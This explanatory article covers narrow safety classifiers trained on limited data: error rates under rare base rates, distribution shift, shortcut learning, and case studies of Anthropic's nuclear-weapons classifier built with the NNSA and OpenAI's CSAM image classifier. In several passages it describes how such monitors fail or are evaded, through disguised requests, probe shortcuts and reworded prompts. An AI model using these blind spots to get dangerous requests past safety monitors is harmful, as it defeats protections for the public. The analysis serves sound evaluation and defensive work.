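# Narrow safety classifiers trained on limited data: what they detect, where they fail, and how they are tested before they may override

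## What a narrow safety classifier is, and why its training data is limited

A narrow safety classifier is a small machine-learning model that recognises one kind of danger within one defined domain. Developers place it beside a larger system, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. When the classifier flags that danger, the larger system stops, hands over to another system or waits for a person. An email spam filter works on the same principle, but a safety classifier's mistakes do more harm, and its developers usually have less real data to train it on.

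The classifier takes an input (a message, an image, a camera frame) and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood of danger. The operator picks a threshold, and any input that scores above it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. Training cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

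An operator can build a classifier without extra training by giving a general language model a written question, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, and telling it to answer 1 or 0. The score is the probability the model gives to "1", divided by the combined probability of both answers. Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that this approach avoids the need for specialised examples but gives up some of the accuracy and robustness that comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Strictly, only fine-tuned classifiers are narrow, and they depend heavily on the supply of examples.

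### What happens when the classifier fires

The mildest response is to send the case to a person, who decides what to do, so a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers look for new child abuse material with a Google tool that sorts images by how urgently someone should review them. OpenAI also has its own classifier for such images. Organisations that want it must have a way to review and report what it flags, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from ROOST, which makes a free moderation tool.

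An override goes further because the safety module acts against the main system or the user before anyone has reviewed the case. It may block a request or pass it to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how flagged biology requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go instead to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. An override can also change what a physical machine does next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a "safety filter" that monitors an autonomous system and modifies or replaces its planned action when harm looks likely. In a car that could mean braking, which is itself dangerous on a motorway if there is no reason to brake. The evidence an override needs therefore depends partly on what the override does.

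### Why the data run short

The most general reason training data is limited is that the cases a classifier must detect are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so someone reading messages at random would find about one example in every 10,000. Hodge and colleagues point out that in robotics and driving, some of the missing cases are also too dangerous or expensive to stage.

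In other cases, examples exist but the developer isn't allowed to see them. Knowledge of what makes a question about nuclear weapons dangerous is largely secret, so for its nuclear classifier Anthropic worked from a list of warning signs that a US government agency had written at a classification level the company could receive. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, so a company such as OpenAI (2026) cannot assemble a training set for an abuse-image classifier the way it would for ordinary images. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop, for *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, that the company had tested the nuclear classifier on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real users' conversations to protect users'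 privacy.

The need for a small, fast classifier also limits its training data. A classifier that reads every request has to be quick and cheap to run, which favors a small model. Anthropic, for example, describes its biology classifiers as smaller than the model they guard. A small model can learn fewer distinctions, so its developers have reason to train it on one subject and leave out the rest.

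Some developers also want a classifier to be narrow because outsiders can inspect a limited scope. Anthropic's biology classifier learns from examples generated from a written set of rules, called a classifier constitution, and experts inside and outside the company could read the draft rules and object to them. Safety engineers have long worked this way. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety claim for a machine holds only within its operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its engineers built it. Within those conditions, a developer can set a requirement that someone else can check, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. The goal of recognising "anything harmful" is too broad for such a requirement.

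Developers can't use some of the examples they want because those examples are rare, secret, legally restricted or private. They also choose small size and narrow scope, which they can revisit if the classifier performs badly. Either way, the training set covers only a little of what the classifier will encounter.

### Error rates, and what the base rate does to them

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of dangerous cases the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it misses, so it equals one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous.

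Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class of case, so developers can measure them on a test set with any mix of the two. Precision combines both classes and therefore depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous cases are among everything the classifier sees. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share πr of all cases is dangerous and flagged; a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged. Hence:

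precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If a classifier has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and one message in 10,000 is dangerous, then in a million messages it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

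Perfect recall would raise precision in this example only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500, less than a tenth of its current value.

A rate that low is also hard to verify. A classifier with an actual false positive rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on 1,000 harmless test cases, yet its precision in the example above would be only 3%. A test with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases is therefore consistent with precision anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%, and a test on a few hundred cases leaves an even wider range.

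Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after a message is flagged. A reviewer may find it worthwhile to open eleven or twelve cases to find one real threat. If the same classifier blocks messages automatically, more than nine in ten of the blocked messages are harmless, even though only one harmless message in a thousand gets blocked.

Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When dangerous cases are rare, the AUC can make a classifier look more useful than it is, because most of the area lies at false positive rates no operator would tolerate. For their stronger classifiers, Martin and Roger use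 a variant that counts only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the low end. The lowest rate it counts, 0.1%, is the one that produced 9% precision above.

### Three ways for conditions to change

All these rates describe how a classifier performs on a particular collection of cases. The training distribution is the range and mix of cases that the training examples came from. A distribution shift is any difference between those cases and the ones the classifier is used on. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts shifts by what changes and what stays fixed, using x for the input and y for its correct label.

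New kinds of input cause covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Anthropic's nuclear classifier faced a similar shift in text when events in the Middle East led users to discuss nuclear weapons in the news, and it flagged some of those harmless conversations. Covariate shift can change both recall and the false positive rate, and a test on the old inputs doesn't show whether either will rise or fall.

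Such gaps also occur within the intended scope. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. It isn't expected to recognize Chinese signs, which are outside its domain, but it may also never learn a rare European sign because so few training images contain it. To catch both kinds of input, engineers sometimes add an out-of-distribution detector, a module that signals when an input looks unlike the training data.

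A changed base rate, or prior probability shift, alters the proportions of the classes but not what each class looks like. Recall and the false positive rate therefore stay the same, while precision changes according to the formula. The classifier in the example has a precision of 99.9% when half of the test cases are dangerous, but only 9% on live traffic. This is the easiest of the three shifts to correct in theory, provided that the operator knows the base rate.

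Often the operator does not know the base rate. The operator can estimate it by subtracting the false positive rate, f, from the share of traffic that the classifier flags, then dividing by r − f, where r is the share of true cases the classifier catches. But if the real false positive rate is 0.11% and the operator believes it is 0.10%, the estimate comes out at about twice the true base rate. OpenAI warns that, with conversations this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

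Concept shift is a change in the labeling rule, so that the same input gets a different correct label. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the constitution behind its biology classifier to permit everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, which the classifier had often sent to the weaker model. Users were still asking the same kinds of questions, but some of the old labels were now wrong, so Anthropic produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Recall measured before such a rewrite shows only how well the classifier followed the old rule.

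In practice, one kind of shift rarely occurs alone. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift (another name for the changed base rate) are too simple for common tasks, and analyses a form that combines them. News of a war could easily cause both, by introducing new ways of talking about weapons and changing what fraction of that talk is malicious.

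### Shortcuts

Developers usually split their examples at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets come from the same distribution, so any accidental regularity in the training set also appears in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of the resulting problem, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

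Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard network learned to classify by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the objects moved. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule, and a test drawn from the same data could not have exposed the mistake.

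Image models recognised cows by the grass around them and failed when the cow stood on a beach. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues write that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because they have systematic biases too.

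Text classifiers for harmful requests also rely on shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal numerical states of the language model they monitor. They trained probes on one set of harmless instructions and one set of harmful questions. On held-back examples from the same sets, accuracy was above 98% for all seven language models they tried. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, the probes detected between none and about 30%.

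Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by rewriting harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled between 8% and 37% of these rewritten prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of harmful questions. They also raised false alarms on 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, to stop a running program). A decades-old method that only counts words and short phrases performed nearly as well as the probes on the original tests, which suggests those tests required little understanding of harm.

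These probes were trained on one harmful dataset at a time, so the collapse is close to a worst case. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used much more varied data, with 18 datasets and 105,000 examples. He left out each dataset in turn, trained probes on the others and tested them on the one left out. The variety helped, but the probes still did worse on datasets they had not seen. For Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used model, the AUC fell from 0.996 on the ordinary test to 0.912 on the stricter one, which means the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one rose from 0.4% to nearly 9%.

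Fomin traced part of the gap to the make-up of the benchmark. Eleven of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts by recognising the source, much as the pneumonia detector did. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the probes' most influential features stopped being predictive, or predicted the opposite class, when a particular dataset was left out of training. But the gap persisted on datasets that contained both classes, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close it.

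### An upper limit on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put the general problem into an inequality. The source is the distribution of training cases and the target is the distribution of cases in use. For any classifier from a given family (all linear classifiers, say):

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Source error is the share of cases from the training distribution that the classifier gets wrong, and an ordinary test estimates it well. The distance d measures the difference between the source and target distributions using pairs of classifiers from the family. Each pair disagrees at some rate on source cases and at some rate on target cases, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier,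 the member of the family for which that sum is lowest. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, and training on source data is unlikely to produce a good one for the target.

The inequality follows from adding three bounds. On target cases, a classifier can be wrong only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

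Estimating d requires a sample of target inputs, but not labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it succeeds, the larger the distance. Before launch there is no target sample. After launch, privacy may restrict one, and people who want to misuse the system will change their wording once they learn that a classifier is screening it. The sampling error is also large. For a linear classifier with 1,000 adjustable weights and a million unlabelled cases from each side, the correction that Ben-David and colleagues add for finite samples, at 95% confidence, is about 0.68, which is more than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

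λ is hard to compute because it requires labelled cases from the target, and the shortage of those cases is why the training set was limited. Ben-David and colleagues focus on cases where λ is small, which is reasonable when a filter trained on one user's email sorts another's. Anyone who assumes a small λ for a nuclear or biological classifier has to defend that assumption.

The errors in the inequality are averages over all cases, so they can be low even when a classifier misses every rare danger. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of 0.01% and a recall of zero. One can apply the inequality to dangerous cases alone, so that "error" means the false negative rate. But the distance is then between the dangerous cases in training and those in use, and estimating it requires a good sample of real dangerous cases.

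Several later bounds partly ease this problem by replacing λ with a direct measure of how far the correct labels differ between source and target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure could take any value if the target contains inputs of a kind the source never produces, because the source data give no information about the correct labels there. Their alternative pairs each target input with nearby source inputs and compares the labels across the pairs. This yields a bound that can be estimated from samples, though it still requires labelled target cases. The bound also loosens as the classifier's output changes more sharply between similar inputs, and a classifier may need such sharp changes to tell bombs from bread.

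Many classifiers do far better on new data than such an upper limit guarantees, so the limit does not predict how well they will do. It is useful here because it shows which quantities a test on familiar data leaves out.

### The harmless side is everything else

A narrow classifier separates a danger that experts can describe, sometimes by listing its signs, from everything else that people might type, photograph or drive past. A small dataset can cover a fair part of the danger as the experts define it, but it cannot come close to covering the harmless cases.

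Suppose a harmless topic accounts for one message in 10,000, as common as the danger in the earlier example. A random sample of 1,000 harmless messages has a 90% chance of containing nothing on that topic. If the trained classifier flags the topic and nothing else that is harmless, it raises as many false alarms as there are dangerous messages, and its precision is just under 50%. Ten such topics would produce the 0.1% false positive rate that brought precision down to 9%. When developers have no real data to sample and write synthetic data instead (examples composed by a model or simulator), coverage depends on which topics whoever wrote the instructions thought of.

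A classifier is most likely to wrongly flag harmless topics that closely resemble dangerous ones, which developers call hard negatives. Biology has many of them. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. If the training set contains only dangerous questions about toxins and harmless questions about cooking, a classifier can fit it perfectly by flagging every mention of toxins.

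Martin and Roger observed a classifier learn too broad a rule in this way. They trained a language model on conversations labelled for cyber harm, using a prompt that asked only about cyberattacks. The trained model also flagged requests involving chemical harm and misinformation. They call this effect "overflowing" and relate it to shortcut learning. An operator may not mind it when the extra content is also harmful, but it is a problem when the classifier flags harmless content such as a chemistry lesson.

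The danger class is narrowly defined, but dangerous requests can be worded in many ways. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so a training set can undersample the dangerous side too. Operators discover false alarms when users complain or reviewers open the flagged cases, but missed cases go into traffic that nobody reviews. In the example above, the five dangerous messages that the classifier misses are mixed in with about 998,900 harmless ones, so operators would have to search that traffic deliberately to find them.

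## A classifier for nuclear weapons questions, built without sharing secrets

In August 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile, announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It is meant to separate questions that could help someone develop a weapon from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The partners could not show each other their best evidence, because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic says working within these limits was harder than the technical work.

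### From red teaming to a list of indicators

The project grew out of tests of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document Anthropic released with that model, dates the formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April, which meant deliberately trying to draw dangerous information out of it. The work took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one.

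In such a setting, testers can ask secret questions and check the answers against secret facts, but they can share little of what they learn with anyone outside. According to the Opus 4.5 card, the NNSA passes on only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its evaluations. That may be enough to tell a company whether it has a problem, but to build a classifier, the company also needs to know what the classifier should detect.

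After about a year of red teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which calls them risk indicators. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which compared the scores with the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

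This procedure let the NNSA apply secret knowledge without disclosing it, since a specialist could say a prompt should be flagged and keep the reason private. But if the NNSA changes a prompt's label from benign to concerning without explaining why, Anthropic learns the right label and has to guess which detail mattered. The announcement does not say how much the NNSA explained its corrections.

Anthropic's account also doesn't explain how the list of indicators became a classifier. Anthropic could have written the indicators into a question for a general language model, or used them to generate examples and fine-tuned a small model on those. Only the fine-tuned model would be a narrow classifier in the strict sense. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the company used synthetic prompts to "train and test" the classifier, but Anthropic's account mentions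 them only for testing.

How much the test results show depends on whether the classifier was only prompted or also fine-tuned. If it was only prompted, the first batch of synthetic prompts was new to it. If Anthropic fine-tuned it on prompts from the same generator, a high score might partly reflect phrasing typical of that generator, the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues' probes learned. The correction rounds raise a similar doubt for both designs, because adjusting a classifier to handle a set of prompts inflates its score on that set. Anthropic does not say whether its final figures came from new prompts.

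### What the published figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Since there were no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73).

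A test of 300 prompts would therefore have contained about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. FedScoop gives the total only as "more than 300". Because the number of misses must be whole, the smallest total above 300 that reproduces both percentages is 312, with 12 misses. Twelve misses fit any total from 312 to about 320, and the number of benign prompts then lies between 79 and 91, so 81 is a reasonable estimate.

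News coverage led with the 96% accuracy, which is the least informative of the three numbers because it depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts in the test. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same Anthropic classifier would have scored 97.4%. The error rates are also easy to mix up. Axios had to correct its story to say that 5.2% was the share of harmful conversations labelled benign, not of benign conversations labelled harmful.

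The recall figure is reasonably reliable, at least for prompts like those in the test. Twelve misses among roughly 230 harmful prompts give a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 91% to 97%. The false positive figure of zero is less certain because it is based on far fewer cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier's true false positive rate is f, and someone tests it on n benign cases drawn independently. The chance of seeing no false alarms at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

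(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials with no errors, and statisticians call it the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%.

With 81 benign prompts, the bound is 3/81, or 3.7%. The classifier could wrongly flag one benign conversation in 27 and still have a realistic chance of raising no false alarms in this test. The actual rate may well be much lower, but the test had too few benign prompts to show it.

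Whether a 3.7% false positive rate would matter depends on the base rate. Nobody has published how often Claude users seek help with nuclear weapons, so this illustration assumes one conversation in 100,000. A million conversations then contain ten dangerous ones, and the classifier catches nine or ten of them. The table applies the precision formula from the previous section to several false positive rates. It also shows how many benign test cases the classifier would have to pass without a false alarm to establish each rate with 95% confidence.

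| False positive rate | Benign test cases needed | False alarms per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 81 | 37,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 | 49% |

At the upper bound, reviewers would open about 3,900 flagged conversations for each dangerous one. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, some 37 times as many prompts as the test seems to have had, and even then more than 99% of flags could be false. With one false alarm, the same claim would take about 4,700 benign prompts, and with two, about 6,300.

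The first row is probably too pessimistic, because it applies one false positive rate to all traffic. Anthropic designed the classifier to sort nuclear conversations, and the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects. Most conversations with Claude are about something else, and the classifier should rarely flag those. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmless and about nuclear subjects, and the classifier flags 3.7% of these and no other harmless conversations, a million conversations would produce 37 false alarms, and precision would be about 20%.

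That estimate assumes the classifier never flags unrelated conversations. If it flagged even 0.01% of them, it would add about 100 false alarms, and precision would fall to between 6% and 7%. A test made up of nuclear prompts cannot detect a rate like that. Anthropic would need a second, much larger sample of ordinary conversations, which should be easier to get because labeling them doesn't require a security clearance.

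The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are independent, and synthetic prompts often aren't. If a language model wrote 81 benign prompts by varying 20 originals, a classifier that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others from the same original correctly too. If the classifier always gets either all the variants of an original right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to 20 trials and the upper bound rises to about 14%. The announcement does not give the number of NNSA examples on which the synthetic prompts were based.

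### One list behind both the classifier and its test

The classifier came from the NNSA's indicators and the test prompts came from NNSA examples, so both reflect the same view of what a dangerous conversation looks like. If the NNSA left a route to a weapon out of both its indicators and its examples, the classifier may not recognise it, and the test would not expose the gap even with more prompts from the same source.

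A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let c be the share of real dangerous conversations that show the listed signs, r₁ the recall on those conversations, and r₂ the recall on the rest. Then:

real recall = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂

The synthetic test estimates r₁, the recall on attempts the list covers, at 94.8%. It doesn't estimate c, the share of real attempts the list covers, or r₂, the recall on the rest. If the classifier caught a fifth of the attempts outside the list, real recall would be about 80% if the list covered 80% of real attempts, and about 57% if it covered half. Both values for c are invented, and the test would have produced the same 94.8% in either case.

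The list may have gaps. The NNSA could include only what it was able to share, so any secret sign must be missing or described more vaguely. The list also drew on red teaming of the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025. Later models know more and can carry out longer tasks, and people who want to misuse them may ask for different kinds of help.

On the other hand, someone without a security clearance doesn't know the classified vocabulary either. Most people who try to get weapons help from a chatbot would presumably rely on public knowledge and terms, which a shareable list can include. Gaps in the list would matter more for a state programme, whose scientists already know some of the secrets and could ask narrow technical questions that look innocent on their own. The NNSA's feedback is a partial safeguard here. Its staff judged the results with their full knowledge, so they could object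 to a label for reasons not on the list, though only for prompts that somebody had thought to test.

In an independent test, one group of nuclear specialists would write the indicators, and another group, who had not seen them, would write the test conversations. The second group could work inside the secure environment and release only the number of misses, so no secrets would leave it. Anthropic does not describe such a test, though something that happened after launch came close to one.

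### What happened on live traffic

Anthropic launched the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards, running on some Claude traffic. Anthropic describes it as a monitor that finds conversations for further examination, and does not mention blocking anyone, so the classifier is not an override.

False alarms soon appeared, including the harmless conversations about events in the Middle East cited earlier as an example of covariate shift. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data do not capture well. Its synthetic prompts had clearly belonged to one class or the other, which probably made them easier to classify than real conversations. This is another reason not to assume that the test's zero false-alarm rate would hold in live use.

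A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes by reviewing many flagged conversations together. A single conversation about warheads and enrichment may look suspicious, but a batch of them about the same week's news is much easier to recognise as discussion of current events. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes the suspicious cases to one that uses more.

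In a cascade, the second stage can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If the first stage wrongly flagged 3.7% of a million conversations and the second stage cleared 99% of those, about 370 false alarms would remain instead of 37,000. But the second stage can also clear a dangerous conversation by mistake, and it does not check the ones the first stage missed, so the whole system's recall cannot be higher than the first stage's.

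This remedy also works better for monitoring than for overriding. A reviewer can wait until enough flagged conversations show a pattern, but a system that blocks answers has to decide while the user waits, often from a single conversation. If Anthropic had used the same classifier to block answers, people discussing the news would have been blocked before the summaries could show that their conversations were harmless.

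The nearest thing to an independent test came from some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was on. It flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. This is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts, because the testers could not have tailored their wording to the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any, and a deliberately concerning prompt may be much easier to detect than a carefully disguised real attempt.

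A company could repeat this accident deliberately to measure the classifier's recall. Testers would plant disguised dangerous conversations in live traffic without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the classifier flagged. The rule of three applies to misses as well as false alarms, so if testers planted 59 conversations and the classifier flagged all 59, the company could claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% for attempts that resemble the planted ones.

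Live traffic also makes it easy to put an upper limit on the false positive rate. Every false alarm is a flag, so when dangerous conversations are rare, the false positive rate can hardly exceed the share of conversations that the classifier flags. If it flags 200 conversations in a million, the rate is at most about 0.02%, and nobody has to review the conversations to establish this. A synthetic test would need around 15,000 benign prompts without an error to support the same limit. Anthropic says that early data suggest the classifier works well on real conversations, but its announcement gives no flag rate. Publishing the flag rate would answer most of the doubts about the 81 benign prompts without revealing anything about weapons.

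### Other companies and later evidence

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. The indicators should transfer well, since what makes a weapons question dangerous does not depend on the chatbot, but the error rates may differ. A company whose customers include many reactor engineers would see far more harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones than a company whose users mostly want help with email, and it would have to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic.

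Later documents from Anthropic add little about how well the classifier performs. According to the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic relies on the NNSA for all nuclear and radiological evaluations and does not publish the results, although they inform the safety measures that the two develop together. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much dangerous nuclear help Claude could give if the classifier failed, which makes it hard to say how much a 5% miss rate matters.

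Nuclear risk has also become less prominent in Anthropic's published framework. The Opus 4.5 card used a capability threshold that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, follows the same division and has no separate section on nuclear risk. It gives no updated miss rate for the classifier, but these changes do not mean that Anthropic has switched the classifier off.

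The partnership ran into trouble in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The order came after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

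If the partnership ended, the classifier would still work, because Anthropic already has the list, but Anthropic would lose the only partner in the project that can check labels against classified knowledge. Its own staff could still correct false alarms about the news, since they can recognise a conversation about current events. They would find it much harder to learn that a new kind of question had become dangerous.

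## An image classifier trained on material that is illegal to hold

Hash matching is the simplest way to detect child sexual abuse images. Software reduces each uploaded image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that specialists have verified as abuse. The platform needs only the fingerprints, so it can search for illegal images without keeping copies of them.

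A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it can't match an edited copy of an image. Platforms instead use perceptual hashes, which can still identify an image after someone resizes or compresses it, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools the guide recommends, turns an image into 256 bits. Unrelated images typically differ in about half of those bits and lightly edited copies in far fewer, so an operator can choose a cut-off that catches most copies and almost nothing else. The list itself can also cause errors. If someone adds a harmless image to it, every platform that uses the list will flag copies of that image.

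Hash matching is about as specialised as a detector can be, because it detects only images already on a list. Its overall recall therefore can't exceed the share of abuse images in circulation that are on that list. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that new images, which the list misses, are also the most likely to show a child who is still being harmed. ROOST adds that image generators and online extortion keep producing more of them. Even so, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has extended hash matching to more sites, according to *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline.

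Finding new child sexual abuse material (CSAM) takes a classifier that has learned what abuse images have in common. OpenAI released one on 16 November 2026 and offers it free to organisations that pass a vetting process. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the classifier gives a main score for abuse and a separate signal for whether the image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has. OpenAI's model card, which describes how the company built and tested the classifier, covers additional internal signals for severe subcategories.

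A learned classifier can flag an image that nobody has verified, but it can also flag images that only resemble abuse, presumably including family photographs and medical images. A reviewer can check a hash match against an earlier expert decision about the same picture. A classifier's score comes with no earlier decision, so the reviewer has to judge the image without one.

### Training on past cases

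Developers can avoid illegal training data by combining two ordinary models, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age. François and colleagues call this a proxy method and argue that it misses abuse images that lack the cues the models rely on. The combination also misses more images than either model would alone. If each model recognises its cue in 90% of abuse images and their mistakes are unrelated, both succeed in 81%.

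According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI instead trained and evaluated the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, the US nonprofit that runs the national reporting hotline, also helped design the classifier. The company therefore depends on outside organisations for its examples, and few people could lawfully assemble a second dataset to check the results.

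A classifier trained on past cases may learn most about the kinds of abuse that existing methods already find, because an image enters the archive only after someone or something detects it, such as a user, an investigator or an older classifier. A test set from the same archive would also lack the images those methods miss, much as the test of the nuclear classifier shared any omissions in the NNSA's list.

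The archive's contents also depend on who files reports. ROOST notes that a small group of companies sends child safety hotlines the overwhelming majority of their reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. A classifier trained mainly on images from a few large platforms may be less accurate on a small forum whose users upload different kinds of pictures.

### Keeping the test images new

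Abuse images circulate for years in many copies, some cropped or compressed. If a developer splits such a collection at random, copies of the same picture end up in both the training set and the test set. The classifier can then score well by recognizing pictures from the training set, which hash matching already does more reliably and with less computation.

Suppose half of the abusive test images have a near copy in the training set, and the classifier catches 99% of those but only 75% of the new images. Measured recall would be 87%, which is 12 points higher than recall on the new images the classifier was built to catch.

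The remedy is deduplication, which OpenAI's model card covers as a separate part of its data preparation. Developers generally compute perceptual hashes for the whole collection and group images with similar hashes. They can then keep one image from each group or put the whole group on one side of the split.

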